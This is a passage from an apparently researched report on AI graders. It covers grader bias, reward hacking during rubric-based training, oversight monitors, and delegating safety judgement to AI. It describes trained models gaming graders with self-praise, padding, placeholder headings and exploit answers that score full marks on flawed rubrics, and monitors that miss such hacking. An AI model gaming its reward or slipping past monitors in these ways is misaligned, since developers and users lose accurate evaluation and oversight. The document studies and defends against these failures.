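The grader ranked human drafts eighth of ten, but it put the nine AI systems in almost the same order as the experts did, with only two adjacent pairs swapped. It ranked its own drafts only one place higher among the AI systems than the experts did, so self-preference explains little of the error. This grader would have given a developer a reasonable answer about which AI system wrote the best reviews, but a badly wrong one about whether AI had caught up with people.

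Differences in taste among the experts can't explain this, because they agreed with one another 86% of the time on overall usefulness. They may have recognised some of the AI drafts by their style, even though the names were hidden. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the grader mistook fluent, model-like prose for quality. A different grader gave a similar advantage to the stories in Tutone and colleagues' study.

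### Safety graders and groups of users

A safety grader can be biased against particular groups of people. If it flags harmless texts (false positives) more often for one dialect or religion, the reward will favour refusing harmless requests from that group, so those users will face more refusals.

Researchers found this problem in the small classifiers that websites used before AI graders. Dixon and colleagues (2018) filled sentence templates with different identity terms and found that a classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as other tweets to be labelled offensive by classifiers. The classifiers had learned this from human annotators' labels, so human judgement isn't automatically the fairer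 standard. We can't infer much about the error rates of current AI graders from these figures, because the systems are very different, but the same testing method applies.

The audits of AI graders in this section mostly concern position, length and authorship. Norman and colleagues used only English text and warn against applying their results to other languages. A developer therefore has to run the group test on the specific grader and policy.

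Suppose the developer collects 200 harmless messages in standard English and has native speakers rewrite each one in a regional dialect. Other speakers of the dialect confirm that the rewrites are harmless. The grader flags 10 of the originals and 24 of the rewrites. The false-positive rate is the number of harmless texts flagged divided by the number of harmless texts:

standard English: 10 / 200 = 5%

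dialect: 24 / 200 = 12%

The gap is 7 percentage points, and the dialect's speakers face 2.4 times as many false alarms.

Because every message exists in both versions, the developer can check whether the gap is due to chance. Suppose the grader flagged 4 messages in both versions, 20 only in dialect and 6 only in standard English. If dialect made no difference, the 26 messages flagged in only one version should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

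The same design works for languages, using translations instead of rewrites, and for religions or identity terms, changing one word in each sentence. Comparing ordinary messages from two groups is less reliable, since the groups may write about different subjects. The developer should also run the test on harmful messages. A grader that understands a language poorly may flag few harmless texts in it because it flags little of anything. That would leave the language's speakers less protected.

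### What calibration, panels and prompts can change

Calibration uses human judgements to correct a grader. Zhao and colleagues gave their grader up to three past comparisons with a similar structure and three on a similar topic, along with the experts' verdicts and examples of good research suggestions. The correlation between the grader's and the experts' rankings of the ten sources on overall usefulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The same number of randomly chosen examples raised it to 0.63, so about half the gain came simply from having examples.

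The choice of grader mattered almost as much. GPT-5.4 reached a correlation of 0.77 without calibration and 0.95 with it. These correlations cover only ten entries, so moving human drafts up a few places changes them a lot. The researchers also drew their examples and test cases from the same 500 comparisons, though they report that the improvement carried over to subfields of AI they had held out. They warn that a grader calibrated to experts may favour conventional academic styles and fashionable topics.

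The simplest way to calibrate a safety grader is to change how confident it must be before it flags a text. Raising this threshold reduces false positives in every group, but it may not close the gap between groups, and the grader will miss more harmful texts. The developer has to recalculate the rates of false positives and missed harmful texts for each group at the new threshold.

Panels of graders can cancel out biases that differ between models, but not a preference that all their members share. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of four families with panels in which one grader shared a family with one of the two candidates, and the winner changed in 18.5% of comparisons. A balanced panel is therefore safer than a single grader from a competitor's family. But even the balanced panel matched the human verdict on only 57.1% of the 266 items on which two annotators agreed, compared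 with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict.

The weights within a panel also matter. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle risks to children, uses a panel of graders weighted by calibration. A plain average of the same graders' scores had a kappa of 0.50 with human annotators, lower than the weighted panel's. *CAREBench* found no strong sign that graders scored models from their own families more leniently, and comparisons between the models came out much the same under either panel.

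Changing the prompt does less to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues removed the written criteria, the average bias was 1.26 places instead of 1.22. When Awuni and colleagues used neutral instructions, family preference fell from 6.7 points to 6.3. Instructions might help more with group differences, since Sap and colleagues found that human annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was probably in African American English. A developer could give an AI grader the same information and rerun the test on the 200 pairs of messages.

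## Training a model on a grader's scores

Suppose a grader scores stories from 0 to 1 and adds 0.2 whenever a story ends by spelling out its moral. A model trained with these scores as its reward will write more and more stories that end this way, whether or not readers like them.

### How a small bias grows

With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the objective is to maximise:

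average reward − β × distance from the starting model

Here β is the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities for different texts have moved from the starting model's. The model that does best on this objective gives each story a probability proportional to:

starting probability × e^(reward / β)

Now divide the possible stories into those that end with a moral and those that don't, and let b be the bonus for a moral. If the two groups would earn the same mix of rewards without the bonus, everything else cancels out when we compare them:

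odds of a moral after training = odds before training × e^(b / β)

The odds are the chance that a story has a moral divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose the starting model ends 10% of its stories with a moral, which is odds of 1 to 9. With b = 0.2 and β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by e² (about 7.4) to about 0.82, so 45% of stories now end with a moral. If the developer trains again on the same grader with this model as the starting point, the odds rise to about 6.1, or 86% of stories. Two rounds have the same effect as one round with half the penalty.

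The calculation assumes that a moral is otherwise unrelated to the reward. If stories with morals also tend to have better plots, morals will spread faster than the formula predicts. If a moral tends to replace something else that the grader rewards, morals will spread more slowly or even become rarer. The formula also describes a model trained until it can't improve its objective further, but real runs often stop earlier.

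Rare habits can grow for a long time before anyone notices them. With the same bonus and penalty, a habit found in 0.1% of stories would appear in 0.7% after one round, 5% after two, 29% after three and 75% after four. A developer who checked a few hundred stories after the first round would probably conclude there was no problem.

Most of the recent experiments with rubrics use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which can magnify a small bonus in another way. For each prompt, the policy model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the grader gives a bonus to the 4 of 16 versions of the bear story that end with a moral, and would otherwise give all 16 the same score. After rescaling, those four stories get +1.73 and the others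 get −0.58, whether the bonus is 0.2 or 0.02.

The size of a bias therefore matters only relative to the other differences the grader finds between answers. The grader that Tutone and colleagues tested gave every AI story full marks for creativity. Training on those scores would change nothing until one story lost a point, and then the reason for the lost point, however trivial, would determine the whole update for that prompt.

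### Planting a bias in a grader

It is hard to tell when a model has started to exploit a real grader, because real graders have several biases at once and nobody has a perfect measure of quality to compare their scores with. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting a known bias in a test environment called CHERRL.

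The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to follow instructions and answer medical questions. One grader scored each answer against a rubric, and a second checked only for the planted feature. The reward was the first grader's score, plus 0.5 if the feature was present. The four features were particular words, a set format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. Because the first grader's score never included the bonus, the researchers could see when the reward diverged from it. They counted hacking as starting at the step when the bonus had created a clear gap between the two and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

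Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The total reward kept climbing while the first grader's score levelled off or fell. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
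|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Medical questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Medical questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Set format | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, features that accompanied good answers spread earlier. This happens when the assumption in the derivation fails, because training that rewards good answers also reinforces whatever tends to come with them. The relationship is based on only six runs, though, and doesn't hold perfectly across the two tasks.

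Once hacking began, the feature usually spread quickly. The exception was the set format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time when asked for it, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Shortcuts that are hard to write therefore spread more slowly. Language models can easily write the fluent, elaborate prose that graders tend to overrate in stories, and such prose often accompanies good answers, so a bias towards it would probably spread early.

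The bias also reduced the model's abilities. On HealthBench, the medical test, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bias towards self-praise. On WritingBench, a test of general writing, it scored 4.5 before training, 4.4 or 4.1 after training without a planted bias, depending on the task, and between 3.3 and 4.0 after training with one. None of these runs trained on writing, so the losses on WritingBench were a side effect.

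Some hacked models lost almost no points on Arena-Hard, a test in which a language model compares pairs of answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's grader rewarded the same shortcuts. If so, a developer who relied on another AI grader to detect hacking could miss it.

The planted biases were probably cruder than real ones. The researchers counted any answer that scored above 0.5 as a success, so a bonus of 0.5 is large.

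### Credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI studied the biases that graders already have. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, and changed only the grader between runs. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was the open model GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the answers but never supplied the reward. The strong grader agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while the weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

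Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training grader had just started to credit. They then calculated the share of these criteria, weighted by points, that all three panel members judged unmet. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

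Starting with a more capable policy model didn't help. In medicine, the share of wrong credit rose by about 25 percentage points whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of wrong credit into three types, which can be illustrated with a rubric for the bear story:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion says that the bear befriends the seal and says goodbye to it, and the grader gives credit for the friendship alone.
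- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The criterion says that the bear explains why it misses home, and the grader infers the explanation from the bear's sad mood.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The criterion says that the ending returns to an image from the opening, and the grader gives credit for any mention of home.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Those proportions also barely changed during training. A better grader therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often, and a developer can check for these three types whichever grader they use.

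The panel is also made of models, so its verdicts can be wrong. On a separate set of answers, its members matched the pass and fail labels of medical and science experts with an F1 score of about 80 out of 100, averaged over the two labels. The strong training grader scored just as well, while the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Some of the 15% to 21% of credit that the panel rejected may therefore have been deserved.

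The panel's mistakes are less likely to explain the rise under the weak grader, because the models' scores on HealthBench's physician-written criteria followed the same pattern, although an AI model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers. The model trained with the weak grader reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gains. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

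### Rubrics that reward adding things

Training on a strong grader's scores can make a model worse even when the grader applies the rubric correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

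The panel also scored the answers from 1 to 7. The trained model gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 2.91 on conciseness, 1.10 on relevance, 0.85 on factual accuracy and 1.02 overall. The judges had no question-specific rubrics, but their general instructions were to score conciseness and to rank a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. Different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. The loss of factual accuracy is harder to attribute to the instructions, since most people asking a medical question would care about accuracy.

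The researchers classified 12,956 rubric criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Another 8.6% went to avoiding faults or checking that a claim is true. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for avoiding faults and checking claims. Answers became 2.8 times as long in medicine even with the strong grader, and they contained more false claims.

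This imbalance is difficult to avoid, because a rubric-writer can list what a good answer includes but not every way an answer could be wrong or long-winded. The evidence that the imbalance is the cause is correlational, since the researchers didn't train a model on rubrics with more criteria for faults.

### Adding up the points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal and attributed it mainly to adding up points. When a reward is a sum, an answer can miss the decision that matters most and make up the lost points with easy extras. If a correct judgement about whether a patient needs emergency care has the same weight as a reminder to drink water, each adds the same number of points, but the reminder is much easier to write.

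Before training the model, the researchers tested this incentive by editing its answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a paraphrase changed it.

They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria specific to each question, which is close to what training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

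The next table shows what happened when the researchers kept the medical criteria but changed how the grader combined them.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, with a shorter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Whole rubric read together, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
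| Protocol-level rubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

A protocol-level rubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. A model writes the groups once, before training starts.

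Grouping criteria, so that a model earns their points only if it meets all of them, changes which improvements raise its reward most. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight and three of them form a group: the triage decision, which the model gets right 20% of the time, a hydration reminder, which it includes 50% of the time, and a third criterion, which it meets 90% of the time. If the grader scores each criterion separately and adds up the points, raising either of the first two rates by 50 percentage points adds 0.05 to the average reward. If the model must meet all three to earn their combined weight of 0.3, and it meets each one independently of the others, the same improvement in the reminder adds 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.027. Improving the triage decision adds 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0675, or two and a half times as much.

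The results only partly support the argument. Adding up points reduced appropriateness by 28.1, and the protocol-level rubric recovered 10.8 of that, or 38%. The remaining loss is compatible with Mahmoud and colleagues' view that rubrics leave out important faults. In medicine, giving one overall score for the whole rubric worked about as well as the protocol-level rubric, and it needs no rewriting. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results this way. In science, however, one overall score recovered at most 3.2 points, while the protocol-level rubric recovered 7.5.

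A stronger KL penalty didn't solve the problem either. At β = 0.04, appropriateness recovered only because the model had almost stopped learning. This is expected from the derivation, because a larger β shrinks the effect of every reward difference, including the useful ones.

### Training on creative writing

Developers already train models on graders' scores for creative writing. Wang and colleagues list projects that have reported failures such as length bias, self-praise and a flattering tone. These projects include *Writing-Zero* (2025), a system for training models on creative writing scores, and *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), which uses rubric scores as rewards.

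*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the most detailed results, which look much better than those in medicine. After training on writing rubrics whose points are added up, Qwen3-4B rose from 49.2 to 64.6 on WritingBench, and from 27.9 to 35.0 on Creative-v3, a test of creative writing. With the protocol-level rubric, the scores rose to 67.1 and 37.7. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna, compared the trained and untrained models' writing without a rubric. One preferred the trained model in every pair, and the other in 98.6% of pairs.

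The rubrics for writing were also harder to exploit with little effort. Mentioning a rubric item without developing it did not measurably raise the reward, but adding material that no criterion required still raised it by 18.9 points. The researchers don't know why writing improved while medical answers got worse. They suggest that the model may have learned to work the extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

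But no human reader judged any of this writing. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the grader almost always chose stories that readers only slightly preferred, so the two judges' verdicts could reflect only a small improvement for readers, or none. The best-of-64 test in *LitBench* gives more direct evidence, because choosing stories by score is a mild form of optimising for that score. Readers only modestly preferred the reward model's choices.

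Much of the gain may also be available without using a grader's scores as a reward. In the same experiments, a version of Qwen3-4B trained to imitate a published set of good answers scored 63.9 on WritingBench and 35.5 on Creative-v3, almost the same as the model trained on rubric scores. For the larger Qwen3-8B, imitation scored 43.8 on Creative-v3, compared with 38.9 for added-up points and 43.1 for the protocol-level rubric. A developer with good example stories should try imitation first, since it gives the model no score to exploit, though the model would copy any faults in the examples.

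An experiment would settle the matter if it trained a model on a grader's scores and had readers compare the model's stories from before and after training, without knowing which were which. None of the training studies here did this.

### When outputs become the same

A grader that reads one story at a time can't tell that all the other stories end the same way. Suppose the starting model uses five endings equally often for the bear story, and the grader gives stories with one of those endings an extra 0.1. With β = 0.1, that ending rises from 20% of stories to 40% after one round of training and 83% after three. Over the three rounds, the chance that two stories have the same ending rises from 20% to 70%. Each story would still look fine on its own, and this would happen even if readers agreed that the favoured ending was slightly better.

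The best available measurements come from medical and science answers, not stories. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked the answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Late in training, the 8-billion-parameter model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria such as "well-organized" without adding much content. In science, every answer ran to the length limit.

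The researchers also tracked entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Lower entropy means more predictable text. In science, the model's entropy between steps 300 and 600 averaged 0.295 with ordinary rubric training and 0.347 when they varied the rubric during training. The difference in medicine was smaller but in the same direction.

A feedback loop could make outputs more similar with each generation of models. If a developer starts the next model from the current one and keeps the same grader, the odds of a favoured habit multiply again, as they did for the moral at the end of the story. The feedback would be stronger if the developer also built the next grader from the trained model and that grader favoured its own style. The evidence for this second effect is weaker, since *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found much less change in a model's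 grading than in its writing. None of these studies trained several generations in a row, so it is unknown how strong any loop would be in practice.

### Changing the rubric at each step

Rubric dropout removes a random part of the rubric at every training step. For each prompt, Yang and colleagues dropped about 30% or 50% of the criteria, kept at least three, and scored all the answers in a group on the remaining criteria. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns no reward when that criterion is dropped.

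Suppose answer A beats a typical answer by 1 point on a single criterion, while answer B beats it by 0.1 on each of ten criteria. If each criterion is dropped independently with 50% probability, both answers lead by 0.5 on average. But A's lead is either 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.25, while the variance of B's lead is 0.025. Training therefore gets a steadier signal for broadly better answers. The average incentive to use the shortcut is unchanged, so dropout should slow hacking rather than stop it, which fits the results.

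With ordinary training on medical rubrics, the score GPT-4o-mini gave the 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, rose to 72%. The score Claude gave it peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell. Dropout, which leaves out some of the rubric criteria, raised Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 by up to 3.0 points in medicine and up to 7.0 in science. In the 8-billion-parameter science runs, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with ordinary training and still fell 18.0 and 16.4 points with the two dropout rates. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

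The peak scores were almost the same with and without dropout, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would gain little from dropout. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training grader's score keeps rising past that point.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find that point without a stronger grader. They put the rubric into the policy model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then calculate how probable those answers are for the same model with and without the rubric. When training goes well, the two probabilities move closer together, because the model has learned to write such answers without the rubric. With the weak grader, the probabilities stopped converging partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The method worked at all three model sizes, but only in medicine and science.

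Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in training records. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut, and searches for the training step at which the model began relying on it. The best version's estimate of that step was off by an average of 20 steps across the six hacked runs. Two simpler monitors that read one step at a time missed three of the runs, probably because a single answer containing a stock phrase looks harmless.

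### Repairing rubrics before training

A developer can also test a rubric for loopholes before training a model on it. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write a bad answer that passes every criterion. In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A second model confirms that the fault is real and serious, and a third rewrites the rubric so that the answer fails. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

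On pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, the best competing method 74.0%, and the repaired rubrics 77.1%. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults without writing a bad answer.

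Models trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all that controlled for length or style. As the researchers acknowledge, this is indirect evidence about reward hacking, because GPT-4.1 judged the results and nobody measured hacking during training.

The method depends on the model that confirms the faults, and *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a checker can matter. The researchers wrote questions that no one could honestly answer from the documents supplied. One asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents contained no prevention trials. A model then wrote a rubric, and an attacker wrote an answer to exploit it. The ivermectin rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%". The attacker's answer scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining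 that the documents gave no probability scored 36.

Across 150 such questions, between 8% and 26% of the rubrics from eleven models scored an unsupported answer at least as high as the honest one. But the measured rate depended heavily on the checker, the set-up that decided whether an answer was unsupported. On 45 harder questions, the researchers changed only the checker and kept one model's rubrics, the attacks and the scores the same. The rate was 33.3% with one checker, 66.7% with another and 75.6% with a third. The study didn't train any models on the rubrics, so it doesn't show how often a model trained on them would find the same exploits.

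For stories, the checker would be even less reliable. A model can confirm that Paris is not in Asia, but confirming that the bear's return home feels unearned takes literary judgement, which graders often get wrong. Repairing a story rubric this way would probably catch contradictions and missing plot points, but dull or predictable stories would still earn full marks. Readers would need to point out those faults, preferably while the model is still training.

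## Deciding how much safety judgement to give to AI

An AI grader that misjudges safety can train a model to give dangerous answers or to refuse people who need help, which is more serious than the dull stories that result when a grader misjudges endings. Developers therefore have to decide which safety judgements to give to an AI and which to leave with people.

### Who makes each judgement

Safety training involves five judgements: writing the policy, labelling outputs against it, checking those labels, evaluating the trained model and approving its release. The table covers the first four judgements in experiments by Mu and colleagues at OpenAI and Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. The human feedback column describes the comparison model that OpenAI trained on annotators' scores.

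| Judgement | Human feedback | Constitutional AI | Rule-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the policy | People at the company | Anthropic's researchers | People at the company |
| Labelling outputs | Annotators | A language model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | A grader model |
| Checking the labels | Researchers, who reviewed a sample every week | Researchers, who tested the labelling model beforehand on 438 pairs | Researchers, who labelled 518 answers and corrected the grader's instructions |
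| Evaluating the trained model | Researchers and automated graders | Crowdworkers | Researchers and automated graders |

Most of the shift from people to AI is in labelling. OpenAI's annotators scored roughly 27,000 answers, four for each of about 6,700 safety prompts. With rule-based rewards, people labelled 518 answers.

Neither paper covers release, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company approved updates to ChatGPT in May 2025. The policy was the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. Training combined reward signals for whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities and personality, and safety evaluations that could block the release. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which they called a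 "vibe check". A small number of users then tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of people. For its most capable models, OpenAI also had people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour, a practice called red teaming. People at OpenAI then decided whether to launch.

### The case for delegation

An AI grader applies the same written rule to every answer, while human annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own opinions. Some annotators, for example, favoured giving a US hotline number to users in any country. An AI grader is also faster to correct, because there are no old labels to replace.

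Speed matters because policies change. Lilian Weng, who headed safety systems at OpenAI when the company announced rule-based rewards, told VentureBeat that her colleagues spent a long time discussing the details of a policy, and that the policy could change before they finished.

Delegation also spares people from reading harmful text. DeepMind collected less data on insults and stereotypes for Sparrow to protect its raters, which a developer with an accurate grader wouldn't have to do. Bai and colleagues hoped that AI supervision would also reduce the need for red teamers, whose work they called "rather unsavory", but their own experiment used more than 42,000 harmful prompts that red teamers had written.

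Bai and colleagues argue that, in the longer term, people may not be able to supervise very capable models without help. If an AI system does a task better than any person, a person reading its output may not notice what is wrong with it. They say an AI supervisor must therefore become more capable as the model it supervises does, and must keep to the goals that people gave it. The first condition is fairly easy to test on tasks with known answers. The second is much harder to test, since a developer who could reliably check a model's judgements wouldn't need the supervisor.

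Weng responds to worries about machines judging safety by arguing that human annotators don't exercise much free judgement either. Asking them to pick the safer of two answers is "not really an instruction people can follow", because they disagree about what "safer" means. A developer who wants usable data has to narrow the instruction, and ends up with the same rules an AI grader would receive.

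### Who writes the rules

Weng's argument is a good one about labelling, because a person who applies sufficiently detailed rules adds little except inconsistency. But someone still has to decide what "safer" means to make the rules precise, so the value judgement moves from the annotators to whoever writes the rules.

VentureBeat gives the example of a mental health app whose developers write rules requiring the model to reject unsafe requests, sound non-judgemental and encourage users to seek help. A clinician might object that the model should ask what is wrong before it rejects anything. A grader would not detect this problem, however accurately it applied the rules.

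Under human feedback, hundreds of small decisions by annotators shaped the model, and nobody had to defend them. Rules let fewer people make those decisions, but also make the decisions visible. Bai and colleagues argue that developers have to choose principles for a model, and can only decide whether to state them. They say they picked their own 16 principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and that a wider group should rewrite them and adapt them to where people will use the model.

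Replacing annotators with an AI grader also removes a way to detect unclear rules. OpenAI reviewed annotators' labels weekly, partly to find gaps in the instructions. If ten annotators interpret a rule in four different ways, the researchers learn that it is unclear. A single AI grader will apply one interpretation thousands of times, and the researchers will discover the problem only if they check the right cases.

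Rewording a safety policy can change an AI grader's verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested graders on the same items with an original and a reworded policy, and between 2.9% and 7.4% of verdicts changed, depending on the grader. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. The researchers suspect that graders took these details as a sign of a stricter policy. Someone editing the policy can therefore make a model more cautious without intending to.

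### Fewer people read the outputs

Bai and colleagues warn that needing less human feedback makes it easier to deploy models that people haven't thoroughly tested or observed, and that may fail in unforeseen ways. Annotators read many answers as they label, including some that are wrong in ways no rule covers.

Under rule-based rewards, people are less likely to find surprises in the answers they read, because a model wrote the gold set's conversations to cover safety categories and propositions that the researchers had already listed. OpenAI's annotators also requested some kinds of answer, such as perfect refusals, but they collected varied answers to thousands of prompts, so they had more chances to find a fault that nobody had listed.

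The final evaluation can't make up for this if it is small. Suppose a trained model gives an unexpected kind of dangerous answer once in every 1,000 replies. The chance that someone who reads n replies will meet at least one is:

chance = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

OpenAI researchers judged 353 answers from each finished model, which gives a 30% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 answers. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 3,000. An automated evaluation can cover far more answers, but its grader checks only for the faults described in its instructions.

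People can read an answer without noticing what is wrong with it, though, as the annotators who favoured the US hotline did. Having people read more answers gives a developer more chances to find an unforeseen failure, but readers still need a way to report anything odd that their scoring form doesn't ask about.

Written explanations from the grader are a partial substitute. Bai and colleagues concede that AI supervision may obscure how decisions are made, and suggest that a model's step-by-step reasoning can make them easier to follow. But they found that their model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate, even when the rewritten answer was much less harmful. Anyone reading only the criticisms would have misunderstood what the training was correcting.

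### When models share mistakes

A developer might hope that a second AI will catch what the first one misses. How much it helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the training grader misses 10% of unsafe answers and the model that evaluates the result also misses 10%. The share that both miss is:

both miss = 0.1 × 0.1 + r × 0.09

If two checks each miss 10% of unsafe answers, the share that passes both is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × r, where r is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated, r is 0 and only 1% of unsafe answers pass both checks. If r is 0.5, 5.5% pass, and if the checks always miss the same answers, 10% pass and the second check adds nothing.

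In OpenAI's experiment, large models trained at the company wrote the artificial examples for fitting the weights, graded the answers during training and graded the automated evaluations. Mu and colleagues acknowledged the risk of shared errors and added outside tools and human judges to reduce it. But a single moderation model selected both the safety prompts for training and the unsafe WildChat prompts for testing, including those in the human evaluation. A type of unsafe request that this model didn't recognise would tend to be missing from both sets.

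Choosing a model from another company reduces the problem less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

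Pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2.2 percentage points in the first collection and 6.6 in the second. Two accurate models also tended to share more mistakes than two weak ones, even when they came from different companies. Comparing this agreement with random guessing overstates how unusual it is, since some wrong options are tempting to anyone, including people. The comparison still shows that a second model is a much weaker check than an independent one would be.

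Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to mark the others, treating the marker's own answers as correct. The markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted any mistake that they also made. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers differed. The overrating was often largest for models from the marker's own company.

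Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern when graders judged written answers. They measured the similarity of two models with a relative of Cohen's kappa, which compares the models' agreement with what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. For example, two independent models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would both be right on 64% of them and give the same wrong answer on another 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so the expected agreement is about 65.3%. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. The full measure uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, so it also reflects their confidence.

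Nine AI graders marked the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and Llama scored 51%.

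Goel and colleagues also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those of other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. If that continues, AI graders will become worse at catching one another's mistakes while people also find those mistakes harder to see. The study found this correlation on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers caution that they can't say what causes it. Safety grading has no answer key, so the numbers don't apply to it directly.

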